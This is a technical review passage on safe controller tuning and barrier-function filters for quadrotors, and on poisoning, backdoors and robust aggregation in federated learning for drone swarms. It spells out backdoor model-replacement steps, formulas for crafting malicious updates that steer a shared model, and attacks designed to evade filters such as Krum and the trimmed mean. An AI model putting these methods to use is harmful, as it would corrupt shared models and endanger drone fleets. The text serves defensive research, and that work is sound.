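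Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune two controller gains on an AR.Drone 2.0. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. It started with a stable pair that performed poorly. In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways while a motion-capture system measured its path. In 30 tests, none of which fell below the performance threshold, the algorithm found gains that gave a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with the setting it was least certain about, which was unstable.

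Those 30 tests don't have SafeOpt's mathematical guarantee, because Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2, whereas the proof requires a value calculated from the problem. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that every implementation they know of uses such a shortcut and therefore loses the guarantee. Calculating a valid β requires an upper bound on a quantity called the RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Engineers have no reliable way to obtain this bound for a real drone. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that a bound set too low can easily lead to unsafe tests, while one set far too high can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

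Fiedler and Menn's alternative needs only a limit on how steeply performance can change and a limit on measurement noise. Suppose a tested gain scored 0.5, the noise is at most 0.1, and performance changes by at most 4 per unit of gain. Performance at a gain 0.05 away must then be at least 0.5 − 0.1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so that gain is safe to test. The steepness limit is still an assumption, but engineers can derive one from physics or detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but estimates its bound from flight or test data, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

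### When a safe setting stops being safe

SafeOpt also assumes that the drone doesn't change between tests, but wear or a new load can make a previously safe gain unsafe. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) tested such a change in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*. The algorithm tuned four position gains on a Crazyflie, and partway through they weakened the separate controller that holds the drone's tilt, which has the same effect as giving that controller the wrong value for the drone's inertia.

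In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs because it was still using the set of safe gains from before the change. The team's version, ETSO, compares each measured score with the predicted score. If they differ too much, ETSO switches to a backup controller, discards most of the old data and starts exploring again.

On the real drone, with a larger change, the continuously exploring version crashed in 2 of 10 runs, as did a version that had stopped exploring and was flying with its chosen gains. ETSO did not crash in any of its runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that crashes in 20 per cent of runs on average would still complete ten runs without crashing about 11 per cent of the time.

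ETSO's safety proof requires a backup controller that works in every condition, a trigger that detects every change that matters, and a drone that survives its first flight after a change. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the algorithm detects the change only after the drone has flown a round with the old gains.

Engineers can avoid some of this risk by approving every option in advance. In *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026), the algorithm can choose only from a finite set of gains that keep the drone within its limits, so a poor choice makes the flight less accurate but not unsafe. The paper leaves changing environments to future work, and this gap is common. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) notes that safe reinforcement learning generally assumes a fixed environment,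 and *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) calls the equivalent problem in safe Bayesian optimisation under-explored. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists detecting a change and retuning the controller among important research directions.

### A speed limit that tightens near a wall

A safety filter checks every command, so it can protect a drone even when the learned controller asks for something dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit. The filter enforces

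dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the drone may use up its remaining margin. The filter passes on the learned controller's command unchanged if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall minus 1. At 5 metres, h is 4. With α at 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at no more than 0.5 × 4 = 2 metres per second. If a gust pushes it towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second, the filter has to limit the commanded approach speed to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 metres per second.

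| Distance from wall | Fastest safe command, still air | Fastest safe command, gust of 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | −0.5 m/s |

A negative command means flying away from the wall. In still air, the drone slows as it approaches and never reaches the 1-metre limit. But if the gust is missing from the filter's model, a drone flying at the fastest permitted speed crosses the limit after 3.2 seconds. It keeps drifting until the filter's command to retreat balances the gust, which happens at a distance past the limit of

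unmodelled speed ÷ α = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 metre

That is exactly where the wall is. A larger α would shorten this distance, but it would also let the drone approach faster, with less room to brake.

### How a wrong wind estimate defeats the filter

Without a measurement of the wind, engineers have to assume a worst case. If they allow for gusts of up to 1.5 metres per second, the command limit at 5 metres falls from 2 to 0.5. A learned estimate can recover much of that speed:

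command towards the wall ≤ α × h − ŵ − D

Here ŵ is the estimated wind speed towards the wall, and D is a margin for error in the estimate. With ŵ at 0.5 and D at 0.2, the limit is 1.3 metres per second. If the estimated wind blows away from the wall at the same speed, ŵ is −0.5 and the limit rises to 2.3.

If the wind reverses but the estimate stays at −0.5, the filter still permits 2.3 metres per second. The real wind adds 0.5, so the drone approaches the wall at 2.8 metres per second, faster than the 2.5 it would have reached if the model had ignored wind. At the fastest permitted command, the drone crosses the 1-metre limit after 2.5 seconds and hits the wall after 4.5 seconds, unless a corrected estimate arrives first.

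*Neural Barriers*, which retrains a small network during flight, calculates D using conformal prediction. The system collects the network's recent prediction errors and sets D so that a chosen share of them, such as 90 per cent, fall below it. In the flight tests, it used about one second of errors and recalculated D ten times a second. D is therefore reliable only if the next error resembles those of the last second, which may not be the case when a drone flies from still air into a strong wind. In simulation, it took about ten seconds of data before D covered the true disturbance as often as intended.

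### Violations on real quadrotors

The wall example assumes that the drone reaches its commanded speed instantly. A real quadrotor first has to change its thrust and tilt, which change its acceleration, then its speed and finally its position. The filter in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for this by applying the barrier rule through four successive rates of change. The team made three real flights among nine cylindrical obstacles, with the filter running on board 250 times a second. The filter steered the drone sideways around an obstacle, and the drone continued towards its goal.

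A drone can slightly violate a barrier constraint even when no learning controller is driving it toward the limit. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor flew down a cluttered hallway and met all its original safety limits, but the combined barrier value sometimes dipped slightly below zero. The paper attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations.

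*Neural Barriers* gives the most detailed count of violations during in-flight learning. A Crazyflie flew figures of eight past two obstacles in wind from three fans, and the filter was meant to keep it at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. The table shows averages over five trials.

| Filter | Time inside the limit | Mean distance from obstacle surface |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.00% | 0.13 m |
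| Robust | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, wind formula based on position | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive, constant wind formula | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
| Network, first training after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Network, first training after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Network trained before the flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Same network after further training | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The robust filter assumes the worst disturbance consistent with its data. The adaptive filters adjust a few coefficients in a fixed formula that couldn't represent the fans' uneven wind, and with them the drone spent more than half its time too close. With the networks, violations totaled 0.6 to 2.1 seconds over a 150-second flight. According to the paper's abstract, the method "guarantees safety at all time", but none of the four network versions kept the drone outside the limit throughout. The formal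 claim is weaker, because it holds only with a chosen probability and only if the wind and the flight path change smoothly enough.

Starting training early made the flights less safe. When the network began training after about 4 seconds of data, the drone spent almost four times as long inside the limit as when the network waited for 20 seconds. Further training before the flight let the drone pass closer to the obstacles but more than tripled the time inside the limit. Each filter had only five trials, so small differences in the table mean little.

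*From Space to Time* (2025) makes the disturbance an input to the safety function. The function was trained in advance for a range of disturbances, so the drone can adapt its limits in flight. The paper compares it with a function trained only for the strongest disturbance, using five trajectories on a real quadrotor.

In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) control exploration by starting with slow flights. Their quadrotor retrains its controller during flight, and the planned path speeds up only as its flying improves. A barrier function keeps the speed increases within safety limits. In about 100 seconds of flying, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. After two minutes of training in strong wind, the drone completed an inspection route in 42 per cent less time. This approach is cautious because each trial differs only slightly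 from a flight that has already worked. It offers less protection against a sudden change, and a faster drone has less time to recover from one.

### What a wider margin costs

All of these guarantees, like Neural-Fly's stability proof, hold only under their stated assumptions. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that wind or a payload can invalidate a barrier function's guarantee. Their method learns the disturbance during flight, and they used it to fly a 38-gram quadrotor near an obstacle in wind of 18 kilometres per hour. The same group's later paper, *Neural Barriers*, reports that training delays caused this method to violate its safety limits.

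Engineers can widen the margin until it covers any plausible error, as defenders of formal guarantees point out, but a wider margin restricts where the drone can go. In the wall example, a filter that allows for gusts of 1.5 metres per second makes the drone retreat whenever it is less than 4 metres from the wall, even in still air. Between parallel walls less than 8 metres apart, no command would satisfy the limits for both walls, so a drone with this filter couldn't inspect the inside of an ordinary building.

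In the fan tests in *Neural Barriers*, the robust filter had the fewest violations of any filter in wind, but it kept the drone about 70 per cent further from the obstacles than the better of the two networks that learned in flight. In a simulation with one obstacle and a changing disturbance, neither the robust filter nor the learning filter had any violations, and their mean distances were 1.59 and 0.36 metres. The learning filter used a simple margin based on recent prediction errors. With the wider margin that the paper's theorem requires, its mean distance rose to 2.62 metres, so learning no longer gave any advantage over the robust filter.

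The real flights also used the simple margin, so they are evidence that the filter usually works in fan-made wind, but they don't test the version with the stronger proof. For a drone that must fly close to objects, the choice is currently between a proven margin that may be too wide to be useful and a narrower one that occasionally fails.

### Several drones exploring at once

With more than one drone, a command's safety also depends on what the others are doing. Suppose two drones face each other 5 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart. With α at 0.5, their combined closing speed may be at most 2 metres per second, so each can fly at 1 metre per second. If one tries a new manoeuvre at 1.5, the other has to slow to 0.5, even though its own controller hasn't changed.

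There may be no safe command. For example, drone A hovers 1 metre from a wall, the closest it is allowed to get. Drone B, 3 metres from A on the side away from the wall, explores by flying towards A at 1.5 metres per second. At that distance, the drones may close on each other at no more than 1 metre per second, so the rule for the gap between them requires A to back away at 0.5 metres per second. But the rule for the wall forbids A from backing away. Only B can resolve the conflict, and a filter on A cannot control B.

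*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) presents a method that trains drones to avoid situations where their safety rules conflict, with a safety filter as a second layer. A strict filter can stop the drones from exploring enough to learn this, so the researchers adjust how they apply it during training. They tested the method on real Crazyflie drones and in simulated dense air traffic.

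A limit can also apply to the group as a whole. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, studied these team limits and rewarded the learners for seeking more varied observations, which reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50 per cent. However, a team can meet its limit even when one drone is much less safe than the others. If ten drones make ten flights each and the team is allowed one collision per 100 flights, the same drone can cause every collision without the team exceeding its limit.

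## How one drone's update can corrupt the shared model

In federated learning, an aggregator combines every drone's update into one shared model. A captured, hacked or faulty drone can therefore change how the whole fleet flies, even if it never goes near the others.

### One client in ten

Federated averaging doesn't limit the size of an update. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data. For one weight, nine honest clients send an update of 0.1 and the tenth sends 10:

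(9 × 0.1 + 10) ÷ 10 = 1.09

The weight moves almost eleven times as far as the honest clients would have moved it. If the tenth client sends −10 instead, the average is −0.91 and the weight moves the wrong way. A client that can guess the others' updates can even choose the result. To make the average equal m, it sends

10 × m − 0.9

If nine honest clients send an average of 0.1 for a weight, a malicious tenth client can make the overall average −0.5 by sending −5.9. It can do the same for every weight, so with a tenth of the data it can dictate the entire model. Adding honest clients doesn't prevent this. With 99 honest clients sending the same average, the attacker would send −59.9.

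An update that large is easy to spot, but late in training a much smaller one is enough, because honest updates shrink as the model approaches its best weights. When the nine honest updates are each 0.1, an attacker's −0.1 only lowers the average to 0.08. Once the honest updates shrink to 0.01, the same −0.1 makes the average −0.001, and the model moves in the wrong direction. In general, the shared model starts to move away from its goal when the attacker's contribution outweighs the sum of the honest ones (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2021, *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries*).

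### Bad data, altered updates and backdoors

Data poisoning corrupts the examples a client trains on, while the client's training software works correctly. The attacker might change labels or stage misleading scenes in front of the camera. *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised drone could also feed in false sensor data. In reinforcement learning, a malicious client can act at random, which *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as a known attack.

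The attacker's power is limited because the update still has to be one that training could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1, so no false data can make it 50.

An attacker who takes control of the client's software can manipulate the update directly, without that limit, by sending whatever numbers it likes. This requires a deeper break-in, and the attacker usually has to keep control for many rounds. In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025), three of twenty clients were attackers, and two forms of update manipulation cut the network's data throughput by 36.5 and 69.3 per cent. Both did more damage than data poisoning, but the comparison was uneven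 because the data poisoning changed only about 5 per cent of the data.

An attacker can use either method to try to plant a backdoor, which causes the model to make a chosen mistake when a trigger is present and work normally otherwise.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Access to the scenes, sensor readings or labels that a client trains on | Damage limited to what training on false data can produce |
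| Update manipulation | Control of a client's software and its link to the aggregator | Almost any change to the shared model, if nothing limits the update |
| Backdoor | Either kind of access, plus examples of the trigger | A chosen mistake when the trigger appears, with normal results otherwise |

Removing the central server doesn't stop the damage from spreading. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports that the effects of false labels spread from node to node over several hops. The attackers in that experiment poisoned the nodes that had the most accurate models before sharing began, and a real attacker might not be able to identify those nodes.

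### Replacing the model in a single round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced the attack known as model replacement. It applies the ten-client calculation to a whole network:

1. The attacker receives the current shared model, w(t), like any other client.
2. It trains a replacement, X, on ordinary images mixed with images of the trigger that carry a false label. It trains slowly, to keep X close to w(t).
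3. It multiplies the difference between the two models by a number large enough to survive the averaging, and sends the result as its update.

With n clients of equal weight, the update that turns the shared model into exactly X is

n × (X − w(t)) − sum of the honest updates

Near the end of training, the honest updates largely cancel each other out. The attacker can then leave them out of its calculation, so it doesn't need to know what the other drones sent.

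The team tested this on an image classifier trained by 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor made the classifier label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. When one attacker multiplied its update by 100 in a single round, the backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100 per cent, and accuracy on the normal task didn't change. Data poisoning alone failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement by 1 per cent of the clients worked as well as data poisoning by 20 per cent.

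The success rate comes from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. It shows that a single client can plant a backdoor, but it's weak evidence of how reliably the backdoor would work on new photographs.

An accuracy test without the trigger can't reveal such a backdoor, as with the marker on enemy tanks in the FIRA simulations. Even if 5 of 10,000 test images contain the trigger and the model gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Checking each class separately would show if the model could no longer detect power lines, but it wouldn't reveal this backdoor, because the model still recognises almost every car.

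### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attacker leaves, honest clients keep training the model, and the backdoor tends to fade through catastrophic forgetting, which in this case helps the fleet. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a backdoor from a single client may gradually disappear this way.

How quickly a backdoor fades depends on its trigger. In Bagdasaryan's experiments, a backdoor triggered by a striped wall behind the car was more successful than one triggered by green paint. The team suspects that green cars look more like the honest clients' images, so those clients' training overwrites that backdoor sooner. In the image classifier, the backdoor weakened after the attack and then temporarily recovered, so a check that finds nothing soon after an attack doesn't prove that the model is clean.

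In a separate test on a next-word prediction model, even a fairly weak backdoor still worked more than 20 rounds after a single attack. That would be over four days for a fleet that completes five rounds a day. A drone's detector might lose a backdoor sooner, because most of the word predictor's weights belong to individual words and each client changes only the weights for words in its own data, so backdoors with rare triggers last longer. But a drone that loses its connection right after the attack keeps the backdoor while it is disconnected, because it receives no updates from uncompromised drones.

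### What poisoning does to steering

These experiments measured wrong labels and words in the models' output. The same kind of attack on a shared controller can cause collisions, although researchers have so far measured this only in simulators.

Anwar and Raychowdhury studied simulated drones that each learn to navigate in a different place and share their controllers after every training run. They considered one attacker that sends random weights and another that trains a controller to seek the lowest reward. They argue that making all actions equally likely is generally easier than teaching the drones a particular wrong one. The attacker only has to cancel what the other drones have learned, and a drone is then as likely to fly towards an obstacle as away from it.

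*Hierarchical Federated Graph Attention Networks for Scalable and Resilient UAV Collision Avoidance* (Shit and Subudhi, 2025) reports a collision rate of over 40 per cent when a simulated swarm that used plain averaging was attacked. The paper's own system, which discards extreme updates, kept the rate at or below 6 per cent. But the attackers sent false positions as well as poisoned updates. False positions can cause collisions even if a drone's model is perfect, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the collisions resulted from poisoning.

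A study of simulated cars measured the effect more cleanly, in a group about the size of a small drone swarm. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents to control a car's speed between two other vehicles that brake to a halt. An agent trained alone avoided a collision in 89 per cent of the test scenarios. When all ten shared honest updates, this rose to 100 per cent. When two of the ten were attackers and the updates were simply averaged, it fell to between 10 and 14 per cent, depending on the attack.

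The agents would therefore have been much safer if they had shared nothing. This was close to a worst case, because the attackers knew the aggregation rule and every other agent's update. There were also two attackers, twice as many as in a ten-drone swarm with one compromised drone. But under plain averaging, the number of attackers matters less than it seems, because a single attacker can double the size of its update.

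### Hardware faults

An update can also go wrong without an attacker. Radiation, low voltage or radio interference can flip a bit in a stored or transmitted number, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced such errors into a simulated fleet of four drones that shared a learned controller, which used a camera image to choose among 25 movements. The team repeated each test 100 times and measured how far the drones flew before hitting something.

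The damage depended mainly on where the error occurred. Errors on the server shortened flights more than errors on a drone, because the server sends its errors to every drone at full strength. Averaging dilutes a single drone's error, and the healthy drones help the faulty one recover. Larger fleets therefore coped better with these faults. However, an attacker can offset the dilution by enlarging its update.

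Errors late in training did more harm than early ones because less time remained to correct them. In a simpler test in which agents moved through a grid, the shared controller always recovered if training went on long enough.

The harm from one flipped bit also depends on how the computer stores the weights. In one of the tested formats, ten bits hold the whole-number part of each weight. Changing the highest of those bits from 0 to 1 adds 512 to the weight, and averaging across four drones leaves the shared weight 128 too high. In a format with four whole-number bits, the same error adds 8, or 2 after averaging. Wan and colleagues tested the formats on a trained controller and found that the one with ten whole-number bits, which had the widest range, was the most vulnerable.

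Sharing updates less often meant that a faulty drone received fewer corrections from the others, but it also gave a faulty server fewer chances to spread its errors.

In the team's remedy, the server saves a copy of the shared model after every five exchanges with the drones. If one drone's reward stays more than 25 per cent below normal for 200 training runs in a row, the server sends that drone the saved copy. If rewards drop for more than half the drones, the server itself goes back to the saved copy. In the simulator, this brought the distance flown before a collision back to more than 712 metres, close to the level without faults.

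On real aircraft, this response could come too late. If each run ends in a collision, the fleet would crash many times before reaching 200 bad runs. The rule also relies on the fault being temporary. When a malicious client makes every drone worse, the rule treats the server as the source of the fault and restores the old model. The client can attack again in the next round.

Extra hardware would catch many bit errors, but it adds weight and uses power. Wan and colleagues estimate that a small DJI Spark carrying three copies of the computing hardware would fly 88 per cent less distance before a collision than one using their software method. For a different simulated drone, the reduction was 9 per cent.

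### From millions of phones to ten drones

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger of poisoning. In many experiments, the attacker controls a quarter of the clients. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, that would mean 250 million phones. The team considers 0.1 per cent of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for update manipulation. They reason that breaking into phones is expensive and that a criminal with such access could make money more easily in other ways.

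At these levels, the damage was usually small even with plain averaging. On a standard set of photographs, data poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and update manipulation reduced it to 82.9. The results for handwritten characters are less clear, because the paper's introduction gives a loss of 10 percentage points from update manipulation, while its results section gives about 2.

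The server provides this protection by picking a few clients at random each round, so a rare attacker seldom takes part. The table compares a hypothetical phone network with a swarm, each with one compromised client.

| | Phone network | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10,000 | 10 |
| Clients taking part in each round | 50 | 10 |
| Compromised share | 0.01% | 10% |
| Chance that the attacker takes part in a given round | 0.5% | 100% |
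| Chance that it takes part at least once in 100 rounds | 39% | 100% |

In a swarm of ten drones, a single compromised drone makes up 10 per cent of the clients, far more than 0.01 per cent. If every drone takes part in every round, random selection offers no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues find that under plain averaging, the model stops learning as soon as the server selects a single client that sends a manipulated update.

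Their scoring method also understates the damage. They compare the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack, so a model that trains well for 1,000 rounds and is then ruined still gets a good score. This method suits an operator who tests every version and keeps the best, but not one who always loads the latest.

The argument is stronger for data poisoning. The team reports that it had a negligible effect even with 10 per cent of clients compromised, as long as each contributed a realistic amount of data. But elsewhere in the paper they describe its effect under plain averaging as "non-trivial" and dependent on the dataset. The experiments cover only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so they don't show that a swarm would be safe from backdoors.

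Shejwalkar and colleagues consider small systems of up to 100 clients in which every client takes part. They judge update manipulation unlikely in these systems because the clients are organisations such as banks and hospitals, with contracts and professionally maintained software. Safety then depends on keeping attackers out, because averaging does not stop one who gets in. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* likewise describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic.

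In Scaleout's military design, the clients are guarded ground stations, so an enemy who captures a drone doesn't automatically gain the ability to send updates. The risk is much greater if the drones themselves are clients, because they fly where an enemy can capture them, along with the software and passwords they carry. Even then, the enemy has to extract the passwords and connect to the aggregator before the operator notices the loss and blocks that drone. If an attacker instead breaks into a drone's software undetected, the operator won't know to block it. If the break-in exploits a flaw in software that all ten drones run, the attacker may control far more than one client.

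## Filtering bad updates from a swarm

If a swarm simply averages its drones' updates, one compromised drone in ten can control the shared model. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of Byzantine clients, which may send arbitrary updates through malice or fault. Most of these rules require access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents. They also create a safety risk because they treat unusual updates as suspect, including those from a drone that has just encountered a new danger.

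### Four ways to combine ten updates

In the earlier ten-client example, nine honest clients send 0.1 for a weight and an attacker sends 10, which makes the average 1.09. With the coordinate-wise median, the aggregator sorts the clients' values for each weight and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of clients is even. Here the fifth and sixth values are both 0.1, so the result is 0.1, and it would be the same if the attacker sent 1,000.

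In practice, honest updates differ, which gives an attacker some influence over the median. If the nine honest values run from 0.02 to 0.18 in steps of 0.02, their median is 0.10. An attacker that sends −10 lowers it to 0.09, and a more extreme value would not lower it further.

The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It drops the c largest and c smallest values and averages the rest. If c is 1, it drops the 10 and one of the 0.1s, and the remaining eight average 0.1.

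Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one:

1. The operator chooses f, the number of Byzantine clients to guard against.
2. For each of the n updates, the aggregator adds up the distances to its n − f − 2 closest neighbours.
3. It adopts the update with the smallest total and ignores the others.

With ten clients and f = 1, each total covers seven neighbours. An honest update's total is zero and the attacker's is 7 × 9.9 = 69.3, so Krum adopts the honest value, 0.1. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

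FLTrust needs a small set of trusted data at the aggregator. In each round, the aggregator trains on that data to produce a reference update and scores each client by how closely its update points in the same direction:

trust = max(0, (client · reference) ÷ (|client| × |reference|))

The bars mean length. The aggregator then rescales every update to the reference's length and averages them, weighted by trust score. If the reference for two weights is (0.1, 0.1), an honest update of (0.12, 0.08) scores 0.98. An attacker's update of (−10, −10) points the opposite way and scores zero. An update of (10, 0) scores 0.71, but rescaling shrinks it to (0.14, 0).

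### How many bad clients each rule tolerates

| Rule | Byzantine clients tolerated | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | – |
| Median | Fewer than half | Honest updates resemble each other |
| Trimmed mean | Up to c, which must be below half | The operator sets c high enough |
| Krum | Fewer than half at most | The operator sets f high enough, and honest updates resemble each other |
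| FLTrust | No fixed limit | The trusted data resemble the clients' data |

The median tolerates a minority of attackers only in the sense that, for each weight, it lies between the smallest and largest honest values. This rules out the extreme results possible with averaging, but a value at the edge of the honest range can still be bad.

Krum's limit comes from the number of neighbours it counts. With ten clients and f set to 5, Krum totals each update's distances to only its three nearest neighbours. If five attackers send identical updates, each update has four exact matches, so its total is zero and Krum can adopt it. Krum can also fail in very small swarms. With three drones and f set to 1, n − f − 2 is zero, so Krum has no distances to compare.

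With trusted data, bad updates can be filtered out even if most clients are dishonest. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the server and one client to be honest. However, it is hard to obtain trusted data that match conditions a drone fleet has only just encountered.

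### When the unusual update is right

Suppose one drone in a fleet of ten has encountered a new kind of cable, and training on it raises a certain weight by 1. The other nine haven't seen the cable and send 0 for that weight. The plain average is 0.1, so the fleet learns a little about the cable. The median and the trimmed mean give 0, and Krum selects one of the nine updates that contain nothing about the cable. FLTrust may also reject the drone's update if its trusted images show no cables, because the reference update would point in another direction.

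Sending the update again doesn't help. The median stays at 0 until five of the ten drones have encountered the cable, so the fleet learns nothing about it before then. The aggregator could set unusual updates aside for a person to examine instead of discarding them, but in federated learning the images that would explain an update stay on the drone that took them.

Taking the median of each weight can discard every client's update. If three clients each learn something different and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every weight is 0, while the average would keep a third of each update.

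In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much robust rules worsen performance when nobody attacks. They trained image classifiers with 20 clients on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Rule | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 82.0% |
| EnCAgg | 98.6% | 81.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 98.6% | 81.2% |
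| FLTrust | 98.1% | 80.6% |
| Krum | 95.3% | 73.5% |
| Median | 97.1% | 62.1% |

On the harder images, the median lowered overall accuracy by 20 percentage points and the trimmed mean lowered it by less than one. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the rules discarded what clients had learned about rare objects, which is the larger concern for a drone.

### Why different data gives attackers cover

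When clients have similar data, honest updates lie close together and a harmful one stands out. If the honest values for a weight run from 0.09 to 0.11, an attacker staying within that range can do little damage. If some clients fly over snow and others over streets, honest values might run from −0.4 to 0.6. An attacker can then push the model the wrong way by sending −0.4 and still look like an honest client. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), hostile updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones as the clients' data diverge.

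Clustering sorts the updates into groups and keeps the group that appears honest. The simplest version always makes two groups and trusts the larger. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this discards honest updates in any round without an attack, and it keeps the wrong group if attackers are the majority. Methods that look for dense groups don't need the number of groups set in advance, but honest updates may be scattered while those from coordinated attackers form a tight cluster.

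EnCAgg starts with at least two clients that the operator knows to be honest. It reduces each update to the two directions in which the updates differ most, then uses the distance between two trusted clients to set how close updates must be to count as neighbours in clustering. A small network then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. These points can link the cluster to honest updates just outside it, which a second round of clustering then recovers. With up to 60 per cent of clients malicious, EnCAgg kept its CIFAR-10 accuracy above 80 per cent, while almost every other method except FLTrust fell below 20 per cent.

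In a drone fleet, guarded ground stations could serve as the trusted clients. But EnCAgg still excludes points far from the cluster, so it could discard the update about the cable.

Bucketing makes honest updates more alike before a robust rule compares them. The aggregator shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the rule to the group averages. Averaging in pairs halves the variance between honest values, but one attacker can corrupt a pair's average. If three of ten updates come from attackers, which the median could otherwise tolerate, they may corrupt three of the five averages, giving the rule a corrupted majority.

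Trust scores reduce a suspicious client's weight without necessarily excluding it. The score may depend on how close the client's updates are to the others, how steady they are over time or how they compare with trusted data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns diverging updates towards a trusted reference, to preserve what is useful in them. An honest update about a new obstacle would then still influence the model, but the correction would weaken the new information in it.

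*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that centred clipping, a common rule that limits an update's size instead of removing it, can give biased results when the clients' data differ strongly and there are many outliers. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) adds a small synthetic dataset at the server and combines updates using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This improved robustness in experiments, but the paper leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

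### Attacks designed to pass the filters

An attacker who knows how a filter works can try to get past it with a small change in a harmful direction. The Min-Max attack keeps its update no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. This gives the attacker more room to alter the update when the clients' data differ more. Other attacks target a specific filtering rule, for example by making Krum choose a malicious update.

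*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the type of attack matters. On MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, random noise left the trimmed mean's error at 6 per cent, the same as without an attack. The Trim attack, which targets the trimmed mean and the median, raised the trimmed mean's error to 27 per cent and the median's from 5 to 23 per cent.

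Most such attacks assume that the compromised clients share information and coordinate their updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each compromised client works alone, without seeing other clients' updates or knowing the aggregation rule. In tests on six standard datasets, with 20 per cent of clients malicious, the attack got past eight defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

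If the same software flaw lets malware into several drones in a swarm, blocking communication between them therefore won't prevent an attack as long as each can still reach the aggregator. In a swarm of ten, two compromised drones make up the 20 per cent used in the main tests.

FLTrust was the most robust, losing less than 9 percentage points of accuracy in all the main tests. But it depended on balanced trusted data: in one test on shopping records, making the trusted data less balanced lowered accuracy from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust where trusted data exist, and otherwise Multi-Krum when fewer than 20 per cent of clients are malicious. They reject the argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues that plain averaging is enough for real systems.

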